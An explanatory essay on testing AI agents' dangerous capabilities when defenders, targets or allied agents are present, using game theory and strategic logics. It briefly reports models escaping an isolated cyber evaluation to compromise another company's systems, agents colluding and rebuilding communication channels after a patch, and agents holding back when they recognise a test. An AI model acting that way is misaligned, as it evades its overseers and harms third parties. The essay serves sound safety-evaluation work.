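# Testing the dangerous capabilities of AI agents when other agents oppose, resist or help them

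## What these evaluations test, and why other agents matter

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm, such as break into a computer network, talk people into acts they would otherwise refuse, or help someone build a weapon. AI developers test their own models, and outside researchers and government institutes test them too. The results inform developers' decisions about whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, and how tightly to guard it.

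Most tests of dangerous capabilities give one AI system one task to do on its own. Outside the test, other people and AI systems will often be involved. Networks have defenders, the people the system tries to manipulate may grow suspicious, and other AI systems may obstruct or help it. Whether the system can do the harmful thing therefore depends partly on what others do, so test designers have to decide whether to include others and how they will act.

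### Capability and propensity

An agent's capabilities are what it can do, while its propensities are what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* uses deception as a clear example, since an agent may be quite able to deceive but hardly ever do it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it is inclined to use its capabilities to do harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice also requires providers to examine a model's propensities as a source of risk beyond its capabilities.

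Danger and misalignment can each occur without the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user, which is dangerous but not misaligned. This is why Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. Testers can then study what the model can do without first determining what it would do in practice.

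Failures are still hard to interpret. An agent that fails to break in may be unable to, or it may have refused, given up early, or recognised the test and held back. The testers may also not have prompted it in the right way. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when the prompt led it to write out its reasoning. Testers therefore work on *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools, extra training or a larger budget to bring out the most an agent can do.

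Not every skill that elicitation reveals is dangerous. CSIS considers a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Musheno wants evaluators to specify which harmful outcome they have in mind, what the person or group pursuing it already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and whether the same skill also helps the defence. Defenders are among the constraints on an intruder, so a test without them provides little evidence of how far the model weakens that constraint.

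### One file, three networks

Suppose a tester tells an AI agent to reach a particular file on a company's network. The *evaluated agent* is the whole system under test: a language model plus its tools, instructions and inference budget (how much computation the model may use while it works). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats tools and inference budget as part of an evaluation's "operational context". That seems right, because ten times the budget can make the same model a substantially more capable intruder.

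Now run the task on three versions of the network.

On the unwatched network nobody responds to anything. The agent can try a hundred wrong doors and lose only time.

On the scripted network, a program blocks certain actions. For example, it locks an account after three wrong passwords and refuses all connections from the guest wing to the finance servers. The program is a *counterpart*, an agent other than the one being evaluated whose behaviour affects the test's outcome. Counterparts can also be people or other AI agents, and they can be targets, rivals or allies as well as defenders. The program has a *strategy*, a rule that determines what it does in every situation it may meet. This is a *committed strategy* because the program's owner fixed it before the test and will not change it in response to the evaluated agent.

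On the staffed network, a security team reads the alarms, guesses what the intruder is after and moves the file. After the run, the team studies the logs and returns the next day with a better plan. The team is an *adaptive counterpart*, meaning one that revises its strategy after observing the evaluated agent, within a run or between runs.

The same agent might reach the file every time on the unwatched network, reach it on the scripted network once it has learned where the blocks are, and never reach it on the staffed one. Each result measures what the agent can do under different conditions, and none of them alone is its "real" capability. Counterparts can also make the task easier, because the people on the staffed network can make mistakes or be fooled, and the unwatched network has no people to exploit in this way.

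A defender committed to a fixed rule can still be active. For example, it might cut a machine off within five minutes of an alarm, reset every password when alarms go off on two machines within an hour, and inspect a randomly chosen one in twenty machines each hour. Because the inspections are random, even the rule's author can't predict which machines will be next. An agent that gets enough tries can learn such a rule and plan around it, which is much harder against a team that is also learning.

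A tester can check whether a defender's rule can be written down before the run, and whether the defender would respond to the same events in the same way, or with the same odds, on run fifty as on run one. The program meets both conditions, while the security team almost certainly meets neither. A game theorist could still correctly say that the team has a strategy, but it would be a very large one, covering how its members will revise their plans after each thing they see.

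The term "committed" comes from game theory, where a player commits by fixing a strategy and giving up the option to change it, and from the logic of ability, the formal study of statements of the form "this agent can bring about that outcome". Evaluators more often call an environment static if nothing in it responds and dynamic if something does. These terms don't show whether a defender can change its strategy. The scripted network, for example, is dynamic even though its defender is committed. Research on cooperation also uses "commitment" to mean a promise. When the Cooperative AI Foundation lists whether an agent keeps its commitments even if doing so leaves it worse off, it is describing a trait of the agent under test, whereas a defender's committed strategy is a condition that the tester sets.

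### How the practice began

A 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes lists nine dangerous capabilities in a table. Several of these involve other agents. Cyber-offence includes skill at evading detection and response by both people and systems. Long-horizon planning includes adapting to "unexpected obstacles or adversaries", and political strategy covers scenarios with several actors.

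The tests that existed at the time were simpler. ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, roughly the ability to escape, earn money and run more copies of itself. OpenAI and its testers had examined GPT-4's skill in cyber operations and whether it could buy certain chemical compounds. Google DeepMind was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to get a human conversation partner to say a word chosen in advance. The partner doesn't know about the game and so has no reason to resist. Mary Phuong led the work on this game. In 2024 she and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which applied a set of such tests to the company's Gemini models, again mostly with a single agent working on a task.

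Carro and colleagues set out to map every element that a capability evaluation may contain, drawing on the design of many existing evaluations. Their framework has an entry for "interactions", which covers the number of exchanges between the evaluated system and the user or evaluator, but it has no separate entry for a defender, a rival or an ally.

Shevlane and colleagues note that a released model might operate in "a dynamic, multi-agent environment", and give this as a reason to keep monitoring and evaluating after release. Waiting until release to test how models behave around other agents looks worse now. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Musheno, relying on a timeline of the incident, adds that weeks earlier models in training had used shared infrastructure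 to coordinate exploits, and that agents rebuilt their communication channel within days of OpenAI's patch. These models were helping each other, and testing one alone would probably have been a poor guide to what they did together.

### Thirty-two papers

The *Survey of Multi-Agent LLM Evaluations*, a college project posted on the forum LessWrong, tried to count the evaluations that put several AI agents together. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind today's chatbots and agents. The survey's newest references date from April 2025, so it describes the field as of about then.

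The survey began with the first 500 papers from a keyword search of Google Scholar. OpenAI's o1 model selected 85 of them, and a manual review, mostly of abstracts, cut these to 29. Two more papers came from reference lists and one from a colleague's suggestion, for a total of 32. To check o1's screening, the survey compared it with a human reading of 30 papers and found that o1 had missed no relevant ones. That sample is small, and it came from the first three pages of search results, where relevant papers are probably easiest to spot. The survey also notes that the search may have missed work published outside the academic indexes.

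To be included, a paper needed a predefined structure through which several distinguishable LLM agents interact with each other or with a shared environment. This excludes some tests with counterparts, such as those that pit a single AI intruder against a human security team or against the scripted program from the example above.

The survey then sorted the papers by the kind of failure they measure:

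- *Miscoordination*, where agents with identical objectives fail to cooperate effectively: 26 papers.
- *Conflict*, where agents with mixed objectives bring about bad outcomes: roughly half of the papers, mostly economic games or party games.
- *Collusion*, where agents cooperate although they should not: 5 papers.

A paper can fall under more than one heading. All five collusion papers used party games. Two used Avalon, one used Werewolf, in which players with secret allegiances try to eliminate each other, and two used word-guessing games.

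The survey also sorted the papers by threat, using five categories that recur in AI developers' safety policies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; persuasion; autonomy; and the automation of AI research. Most papers addressed none of these. Three addressed persuasion, one autonomy and one AI research, while none addressed cybersecurity or weapons. The survey says that "most" threat models had no multi-agent evaluation, but by its own counts this was true of only two of the five. The count for persuasion is also generous, because the survey included party games, while the policies concern things like political influence across a whole country.

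Party games like Avalon are poor tests of propensity because players are supposed to lie. An agent that lies well in the game has shown that it could keep a secret with an accomplice, but almost nothing about whether it would do so at work. The survey proposes tests closer to real threats. In one, a research agent and its supervisor are secretly instructed to misreport whether a safety method works, and they succeed if they convince a neutral judge. This would still test capability, since the tester gives the agents the bad goal, but it would at least measure the skill in a setting where deception is a real concern.

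Newer work has filled part of this gap. *Colosseum* (2026) audits cooperative multi-agent systems for collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) measures propensity by offering agents a secret tool that would give them an unfair advantage and recording whether they take it, with harmless tools as a control. Its two environments, Liar's Bar and Cleanup, are still games. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* presents GT-HarmBench, which tests whether language models can coordinate when only cooperation will avert disaster.

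There is a reasonable case for using fewer multi-agent tests, or none. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that simple games generalise badly and that results from complicated scenarios are hard to interpret, so researchers would learn more by measuring an agent's properties one at a time. The survey acknowledges that some single-agent tests are relevant to group failures, and cites one that measures, without a second agent, the skills needed to sabotage a large research project. If an agent can't perform a step that every route to the harm requires, a tester doesn't need a second agent to show that it will fail.

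An agent that has all the component skills is harder to judge. The Foundation itself notes that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) argues that the weaknesses of single agents do not fully explain the risks of multi-agent settings. The survey adds that separate skills are a weak guide to behaviour that unfolds over thousands of steps or has intermediate stages nobody can score.

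### What a designer has to decide

In the file example, the designer has to decide before the first run which claim the test is for. A summary would reduce both "the agent can reach the file if nobody responds" and "the agent can reach the file whatever the security team does" to "the agent can reach the file", but evidence for one may not support the other. A claim that the agent *cannot* reach the file needs the same care, since an agent that loses to today's security team might still beat the scripted program.

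The designer also has to decide which other agents to include, and whether they should follow a fixed rule or learn. Leaving them out is equivalent to including agents that never do anything.

Results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into preparing each side. A strong agent with poor tools can lose to a mediocre defender, while even a mediocre agent can beat a defender that had no time to prepare. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns of false reassurance when agents look cooperative only because they are too inept to pursue their own goals. An intruder can likewise look harmless because evaluators put too little work into its prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls for strong baselines and matched inference budgets before anyone concludes that a group of agents can do more than a single model. Equal resources are not always right for a contest, because real attackers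 and defenders seldom have them. But readers need to know what each side had in order to tell whether the agent won because it was capable or because the defender was under-resourced.

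## Stating the claim: able against which strategies?

The claim "the agent can reach the file" can be read in at least four ways, depending on what we assume about everyone else on the network. A few symbols let us distinguish these readings and work out which ones imply others.

### Four readings of "can"

Let *a* stand for a strategy of the evaluated agent and *d* for a strategy of its counterpart, here a defender. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Suppose for now that the outcome involves no chance, so *a* either works against *d* or fails.

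- *Proactive ability*: ∃a ∀d, a works against d. One strategy works whatever the defender does. The agent could announce its plan in advance and still reach the file.
- *Reactive ability*: ∀d ∃a, a works against d. For each defence some reply works, but the agent may need a different reply each time.
- *Ability against a committed defence*: ∃a, a works against d\*, where d\* is one committed strategy that the tester has named.
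- *Ability against a mix*: ∃a, Pr(a works against d) ≥ t. The tester draws *d* at random from a stated mix of counterparts, and *t* is a stated threshold such as 0.8.

The terms "proactive" and "reactive" come from *A Logic for Conditional Local Strategic Reasoning* (Goranko and Ju, 2022). They differ only in the order of the quantifiers. Suppose the file is in a room with two doors and a single guard stands at one of them. Wherever the guard stands, the other door works, so the intruder has reactive ability. It lacks proactive ability because no single door works for both positions of the guard. An intruder that can see the guard gets in every time, while one that can't gets in half the time if the guard picks a door by tossing a coin.

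Proactive ability implies all the rest, because an attack that works against every defence works against d\* and against any mix. Reactive ability implies ability against a committed defence, as long as d\* is among the defences considered, but it doesn't imply ability against a mix at a high threshold. If the room has ten doors and one, chosen at random, is left unguarded each night, an intruder with time to try only one door will succeed one night in ten, even though every night one of the doors would have worked.

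Success against a mix of defences implies very little about success against any particular one. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may be failing against every guard it meets, if four-fifths of the networks have no guard.

Real attacks succeed only some of the time, so the tester can replace "*a* works against *d*" with "p(a, d) ≥ t", where p(a, d) is the probability that *a* succeeds against *d* and *t* is a threshold. For a mix, the tester averages p(a, d) over the defences in it. The implications above still hold if *t* is the same throughout.

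Reactive ability also involves an assumption about what the agent knows. Even if a working reply exists for every defence of the network, this helps the agent only if it can tell which defence it is facing. Logicians address this by requiring a *uniform* strategy, which *Representing Strategies* (Duijf and Broersen, 2016) defines as one that prescribes the same action in all situations the agent can't tell apart. A tester who claims reactive ability should therefore report what the agent knew about the defence and how it found out.

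### Alternating-time temporal logic

The standard logic of proactive ability grew out of the study of computer programs that have to work whatever their surroundings do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) describes a game in which every player chooses a move at each step, and the moves together determine the next state. A strategy maps the whole history so far to the player's next move. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the player or group A has a strategy that brings about φ however everyone else moves. If *i* is the intruder and ◇ means "eventually", then ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇file means that the intruder can make sure it eventually reaches the file.

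The logic, ATL for short, defines the exact meaning of this formula through a contest between a protagonist, who moves for A, and an antagonist, who moves for everybody else. The contest therefore treats all the other players, including bystanders, as one coordinated opponent. The antagonist moves second in each round, so it can react to the protagonist's move.

That standard is very demanding for an intruder. The antagonist may unplug the file server, so hardly any attack will meet the standard, and an agent's failure to meet it isn't very reassuring.

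Even when an agent has no guaranteed attack, the defender may have no guaranteed defence. Alur and colleagues distinguish what a player can *enforce* from what it cannot *avoid*, and illustrate the difference with a small game. Two players each choose 1 or 2 at the same moment, and the proposition p is true if the numbers match. Player 1 can't enforce p, since player 2 may choose the other number. But player 2 can't avoid p either, since player 1 may happen to choose the same one. In games where the players take turns, one of them always has a guaranteed strategy. Intruders and defenders usually act at the same time, so a tester has to check separately whether the agent has a guaranteed attack and whether the defender has a guaranteed defence.

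The claim also depends on which opponents "every" covers. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) points out that ATL measures success "no matter what the other agents do", which differs from success whatever strategies they choose. When agents have limited sight or memory, the usual semantics imposes those limits only on the agents named in the formula, so the others may play as though they see and remember everything. An agent could then count as unable because it would lose to a defender who sees every keystroke, even though no such defender exists.

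When players have full information, a computer can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the size of the game. Alur and colleagues show that there is no general procedure for checking one when players have only partial information, as they do on any real network. Even with a complete model of the network, a tester couldn't always calculate whether the formula holds.

### Commitment functions

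ATL has no names for strategies, so it can't express "the intruder can reach the file if the program keeps to its lockout rule". *Alternating-time temporal logic with explicit strategies* (Walther, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) added the names in a logic called ATLES, which attaches a *commitment function* ρ to the ability formula. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) explains that ρ is a partial function from agents to named strategies, so it may leave some agents out. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ρ φ means that A can ensure φ while the agents listed in ρ follow their assigned strategies.

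In the scripted network from the file example, a program locks accounts and blocks certain connections. If ρ assigns those rules to the program, then ⟨⟨i⟩⟩_ρ ◇file means that the intruder can reach the file as long as the program follows its rules, whatever anyone else does. The company's employees aren't in ρ, so they count as opponents and may do anything. To describe the unwatched network, ρ would have to assign "do nothing" to every employee.

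Writing out ρ helps a test designer because the designer must assign every agent to A, to ρ, or to the unrestricted opponents. If the designer leaves an employee out of the test, that employee is still in ρ, with the strategy "do nothing".

*A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) presents an earlier logic in which committing to a strategy deletes the agent's other options from the game. In its example, three agents share a rocket, and the task is to get cargo from London to Paris. Agents 2 and 3 can together load, refuel, fly and unload, which are all the skills the task requires. They still can't guarantee delivery, because agent 1 can cancel the loading by trying to unload at the same moment. Once agent 1 commits to doing nothing, agents 2 and 3 can guarantee delivery, although their own skills haven't changed. Success on a *static range*, a simulated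 network in which no defender acts during the test, similarly shows what an agent can do when its opponent is committed to doing nothing.

A claim about ability can also contain another claim about ability, and then it matters whether the agent can revoke its strategy. One example is the claim that an intruder can stay hidden forever while always remaining able to take the file. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2007), in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, note that ATL no longer holds an agent to its strategy when evaluating the goal. An intruder that stays hidden only by never touching the file can therefore satisfy the claim, because it could drop that strategy and take the file. If the tester means that the intruder can take the file and stay hidden, the tester has to look for a single strategy that does both.

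Many defenders can choose what to do, but only within limits. *The Alternating-Time μ-Calculus With Disjunctive Explicit Strategies* (Humml, Schröder and Pattinson, 2023) extends ATLES so that an agent can commit to a list of permitted moves. One of its examples is an intrusion-prevention system that may drop suspicious packets or block the attacker's address. The order of the quantifiers also matters here, because the logic counts an agent as able to achieve something against a list if a single move works against everything on it. Having a different winning move for each item is a weaker property.

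Humml and colleagues also let the committed agent choose from the list again at every step, and they use rock-paper-scissors to explain why. Two players play every day to decide who does the dishes. If one player chooses once and sticks with it, the other can win every round after the first, because the first round reveals the choice. This doesn't work against a player who chooses again each day. Testers can make the mistake of calling a defender "random" when it draws one of three rules at the start and keeps it for fifty runs. An agent that remembers earlier runs will soon be facing a known, committed defence.

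### Counterparts with goals of their own

Goranko and Ju argue that unconditional ability is seldom the right notion outside purely adversarial games, because other agents usually have their own goals and aren't just trying to stop you. Their logic therefore concerns what an agent can achieve given that the others act to secure their own goals.

In their main example, Alice is coming to campus to meet her supervisor in his office, the library or the café, and Bob wants to run into her. If Bob knows which place she has chosen, he can go there, which is reactive ability. If he doesn't know, but all three places are in a building with one entrance, he can wait at the entrance, which is proactive ability because one action works for all of her choices. Both abilities have the same quantifiers as before, except that ∀d now covers only Alice's actions that guarantee her own goal. Goranko and Ju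 adopt "proactive implies reactive" as an axiom, and they give a small game in which the converse fails because each of the counterpart's two good actions requires a different reply. Their third operator, for cooperation, holds when the counterpart has an action that secures its own goal and also enables the agent to secure the agent's goal. That would suit tests in which the counterpart is an ally. All three operators apply only to single actions, so applying them to a long intrusion is an extrapolation.

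*Completeness of two fragments of a logic for conditional strategic reasoning* (Li and Ju, 2024) uses a card game to show that an agent's ability can depend on whether its counterpart is assumed to act sensibly. Alice and Bob each show one card at the same time, and each card has two numbers. Alice wins if her first number is higher than Bob's, and Bob wins if his second number is higher than Alice's. Alice holds (6,3), (5,8) and (1,9), while Bob holds (4,6), (3,4) and (2,9). No card guarantees Bob a win, since his best second number, 9, only ties with Alice's (1,9). But Alice has no good reason to show (1,9), because it always loses on the first number and her other two cards always win. Bob's (2,9) beats both of those cards on the second number. Bob therefore lacks an unconditional ability to win, but he can guarantee a win if Alice plays to win.

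A security team is in a similar position, because it has to keep the company running. "The agent can reach the file against any defence that keeps the payroll system working" seems to me a much more useful claim than the ATL version, which is false if the team can unplug the server. But the tester should check that such a defence exists. If none does, the claim is trivially true because it covers no defences. Goranko and Ju point out that their reactive operator behaves the same way when the counterpart's goal is impossible.

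### Two attacks and three defences

In game theory, commitment mostly concerns who moves first and what the other side sees. In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm, the *leader*, fixes its output, and another, the *follower*, observes this before choosing its own. The follower plays a *best response*, the strategy that does best against the leader's. The leader may also commit to a random mix of strategies, in which case the follower learns the odds but not which strategy was drawn.

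In this example, an attacker has two attacks, E and Q. The defender can do nothing, harden the network so that it is more difficult to get into, or monitor it. The table gives the probability that each attack succeeds under each of the defender's options.

| | No defence | Hardening | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack E | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attack Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The attacker tries to raise the score and the defender tries to lower it. How well the attacker does depends on which side commits to a strategy and what that strategy is.

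**No defence: 0.9.** The attacker chooses the larger of 0.9 and 0.7, so it uses E. A static range would produce this score.

**An attacker who knows which single defence is in place can succeed with probability at least 0.6.** The best response is Q against hardening and E against monitoring, and each succeeds with probability 0.6. With no defence, the best response is E, which succeeds with probability 0.9. This is reactive ability, and it fits a company that installs one product and leaves it unchanged for a year while intruders probe it.

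**If the defender sees which single attack is coming, the attacker gets 0.2.** The defender hardens the network against E, which leaves the attacker 0.2, and monitors against Q, which leaves 0.1. An attacker who has to fix one attack in advance will choose E, so its proactive ability is 0.2.

It is no accident that 0.2 is less than 0.6. Take any attack a′ and any defence d′. The worst that can happen to a′ is at most p(a′, d′), and the best that any attack can do against d′ is at least p(a′, d′). This is true of every such pair, so

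max over a of (min over d of p(a, d)) ≤ min over d of (max over a of p(a, d)).

This is the *minimax inequality*, which means that a side never gains by having to show its choice first. It is also the numerical version of "proactive implies reactive".

**Both sides may mix: about 0.38.** The defender will never choose to do nothing, because hardening leaves the attacker worse off whichever attack it uses (0.2 instead of 0.9 for E, and 0.6 instead of 0.7 for Q). That leaves two defences. Suppose the attacker uses E with probability x and Q otherwise. Its chance of success is

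- against hardening: 0.2x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 − 0.4x
- against monitoring: 0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.5x

The defender will choose the defence that gives the attacker the lower chance of success. One of these chances falls as x grows and the other rises, so the attacker does best where they are equal: 0.6 − 0.4x = 0.1 + 0.5x, which gives x = 5/9. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.6 − 0.4 × 5/9 = 17/45, or about 0.38, against either defence.

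Now suppose that the defender hardens with probability y and monitors otherwise. Attack E succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.4y and attack Q with probability 0.1 + 0.5y. The attacker will use whichever is higher, so the defender also does best where they are equal, at y = 5/9, which again gives 17/45. The attacker can guarantee itself this probability of success and the defender can keep it from getting more, so neither can expect to do better against a competent opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees are always equal when two sides with directly opposed interests and finitely many options can mix their options.

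Mixing helps whichever side commits first. A defender who commits to a single option concedes 0.6, but one who commits to the 5/9 mix concedes only 0.38, even if the attacker knows the odds. Likewise, an attacker gets 0.2 by committing to a single attack and 0.38 by committing to a mix. Mixing also protects the attacker from a defender who learns from the logs. If the attacker uses E every time, the defender will soon push it down to 0.2, but if the attacker keeps mixing at 5/9, the defender can't use the logs to push it below 0.38.

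The example also shows why "the agent can't do it" is ambiguous. With a threshold of 0.5, each attack has a defence that keeps its success rate below the threshold. None of the three defences does this for both attacks, but the mixed defence does.

A claim about a stated mix of networks gives a different number. If half the networks have no defence, three in ten are hardened and two in ten are monitored, E succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.63, and Q with probability 0.55. The attacker would therefore use E, which makes the score 0.63.

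All of these values depend on which attacks and defences are listed. Adding a third attack could raise them, and adding a fourth defence could lower them. Nobody has a complete list of either for a real network, so finding a best response takes a search.

### When committing first is an advantage

In the example, one side gains what the other loses, and a leader who mixes well only avoids being worse off. When interests are only partly opposed, the leader can end up better off. Suppose the defender loses 1 point by watching the network. If the attacker breaks in while nobody is watching, the defender loses 10 points and the attacker gains 1. If the attacker breaks in while the defender is watching, the attacker loses 3 points and does no damage.

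If both choose at the same time, the only stable outcome is for the defender to watch at random a quarter of the time and the attacker to attack at random a tenth of the time. The attacker then expects 0 whether it attacks (3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0) or stays away, and the defender expects to lose 1 whether it watches or not (1/10 × 10 = 1). If the defender instead goes first and credibly announces that it will watch at random slightly more than a quarter of the time, the attacker does better by staying away, and the defender's average loss falls to just over 0.25. The defender would lose 1 if it announced a constant watch and 10 if it announced no watch, so it benefits from going first only if it announces a random mix.

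von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a general result of this kind. A leader who can commit to a mix does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the game with simultaneous moves, a Nash equilibrium being a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) adds that, apart from degenerate cases, if the leader's best commitment is a single option, then it and the follower's best response already form a Nash equilibrium. So a leader who does strictly better than every equilibrium must be mixing.

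The defender in this example gains by deterring attacks, but a capability test leaves deterrence out because the tester has told the agent to attack. If the agent stayed away because the odds were poor, the tester would learn something about its propensities but nothing about its skill. The version with directly opposed interests is therefore usually the right one for capability claims.

### Which side has to play its best

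In ATL, an agent is able to do something if a suitable strategy exists, but a language model may be unable to find that strategy or carry it out. Yadav and Sardina deal with a similar gap by allowing an agent only the strategies that its library of plans supports. In their gold-collecting game, an agent without the plans for picking up gold may lose a game that it could otherwise win. In a claim about what a particular agent can or cannot do, *a* should likewise cover only the strategies that the agent can find and execute with its tools and budget.

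The quantifiers in a claim determine what the tester has to do. One good example is enough to support a "there is" claim, but to support a "for every" claim the tester has to search for the strongest exception and fail to find it. If the attacker in a test is badly prepared, a capability claim that passes is still sound, but a claim of inability, or a claim that a defence holds, may be false. If the defender is badly prepared, a claim about that particular defence is unaffected, but any claim that the agent can succeed whatever the defender does is overstated.

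The claim "this defence holds" is broader than "this agent can't get past this defence", because the defence must also stop other attackers. The broadest claim of inability is that the agent would fail against any counterpart. To support that claim, the tester has to give the agent the counterpart that suits it best. Often this will mean having no defender, but it may mean including an employee the agent can fool.

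The last column of the table uses the numbers from the worked example. They are true probabilities, which a real test can only estimate from a limited number of runs.

| Claim | With quantifiers | Side whose play must be optimised | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the agent can succeed against defence d\* | ∃a: p(a, d\*) ≥ t | Neither, since one attack that reaches t is enough. Work on the agent makes it easier to find. | True against hardening for t up to 0.6 |
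| Capability: the agent can succeed against a stated mix | ∃a: average of p(a, d) ≥ t | Neither, but the weights in the mix must be right | True for t up to 0.63 |
| Capability: whatever the defence, the agent has a reply | ∀d ∃a: p(a, d) ≥ t | The defender, looking for the defence with the weakest best reply | True for t up to 0.6 against single defences |
| Capability: one plan succeeds whatever the defence | ∃a ∀d: p(a, d) ≥ t | The defender, playing against that plan | True for t up to 0.2, or 0.38 if the plan may mix |
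| Inability: the agent cannot succeed against defence d\* | ∀a: p(a, d\*) < t | The evaluated agent | True against hardening for t above 0.6 |
| Inability: the agent cannot succeed against anyone | ∀a ∀d: p(a, d) < t | The evaluated agent, with the counterpart that suits it best | True for t above 0.9 |
| "This defence holds" | ∀a, for any attacker: p(a, d\*) < t | Every attacker that the defence has to stop | True of the 5/9 mix for t above 0.38, if E and Q are the only attacks |

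## Choosing, fixing and weighting the other agents

A tester can check whether an agent can reach a file against a particular defence only after someone has built that defence. The tester has to choose one or more other agents, keep each of them the same in every run, and turn the evaluated agent's scores against them into an answer. A mistake at any of these steps can change the result even when the evaluated agent stays the same.

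### Six kinds of counterpart

The options in this table run roughly from the least to the most demanding for the tester.

| Counterpart | Cost | Repeatability | Realism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | High, since only the agent varies | Fits unwatched systems only | Readers take the score for success against a defence |
| Scripted program | Some work to write, then cheap | High | Good for automatic blocks, poor for people | The agent learns the rule or finds a case its author forgot |
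| Frozen language model with a fixed prompt | Model fees on every run | Moderate, since its wording varies | Can talk and improvise, but in one style | It drifts out of its role |
| Varied set of frozen agents | The same, times the number of agents | Moderate | Better, if the differences matter | Several members are near-copies |
| Adaptive agent | High | Low | Closer to a live opponent | Each run measures a different opponent |
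| Human experts | Highest | Lowest | Highest, if their skill and time match the real case | Too few runs, uneven skill, tiredness |

It makes sense to test an agent first with no other agents present. An agent that can't reach the file on an unwatched network will rarely reach it on a watched one, so the tester can save the expensive runs for agents that pass. The exception is an agent that needs to fool someone or get their help, since it may fail alone but succeed when others are present.

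A scripted counterpart can be quite sophisticated. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs that keep explicit beliefs about the other player, including what that player believes. The programs update these beliefs by a fixed rule, which makes them committed counterparts even though they react to every move. Because the tester knows the rule, they can also check whether a model that wins is actually predicting its opponent. Structured prompting and extra training improved play in several settings, but the models remained weak at predicting their opponents. GPT-5.4 predicted and chose better when given correct beliefs about the opponent, but it didn't reliably work these out from the history of play. An intruder briefed on the defence may likewise do much better than one that has to find out for itself.

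A frozen language model is useful as a target or a colleague because it can hold a conversation. Its weights and instructions stay the same, but it may answer the same message differently each time. Another model with the same prompt may also be a much easier target.

An automated counterpart can also adjust to what the agent does. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a tester built from language models that pressures an agent over several turns and then has other models score the transcript. A small model running locally could put useful pressure on agents built on much larger models, although Bousetouane recommends checking it against a larger tester in subtle cases. A counterpart trained specifically to beat the evaluated agent is an even harder test.

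Bousetouane, who works at the company behind ProofAgent Harness, considers expert review expensive, slow, inconsistent and too laborious to repeat for every new version of an agent. The company has an interest in that view, but it is hard to dispute for a test that needs fifty runs. With ProofAgent Harness, experts prepare the test in advance and the software runs it. The test can still use the experts' knowledge of what tends to go wrong, but it loses most of their ability to improvise.

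### Counterparts the agent has never met

If developers know which counterparts a test uses, they can tune an agent to them. In image recognition, researchers avoid the same problem by scoring a program on pictures it never saw in training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, applied this idea to agents that learn games by trial and error. Their test suite, Melting Pot, hides the other players instead of the pictures:

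1. The designers build a *substrate*, which is the map, objects and rules of a game. The first version had 21 substrates, for 2 to 16 players.
2. They train a *background population* of bots by rewarding the behaviour they want. In the game Clean Up, players harvest berries, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. One bot cleans only if others are cleaning.
3. They watch each bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that doesn't do what they trained it to do.
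4. Developers train the agents under test, the *focal population*. They have unlimited access to the substrate and none to the bots.
5. The designers put the two populations together, which makes a *scenario*. In *resident* mode the focal agents are the majority, and in *visitor* mode they are the minority. The agents get no further training.
6. The designers average the rewards of the focal agents only and rescale the result, so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1.

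Two reference agents give a rough idea of the possible range. One moves at random, while the other, the "exploiter", trains directly on the test scenario.

Leibo and colleagues built more than 80 scenarios and found agents that did well in training but badly with unfamiliar ones. In a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperation earns the highest reward but is risky if others won't join in, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own. With unfamiliar bots they scored much closer to random. They had only ever met cooperators, so the defectors took advantage of them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also tests agents that know the substrate but have never met the background population.

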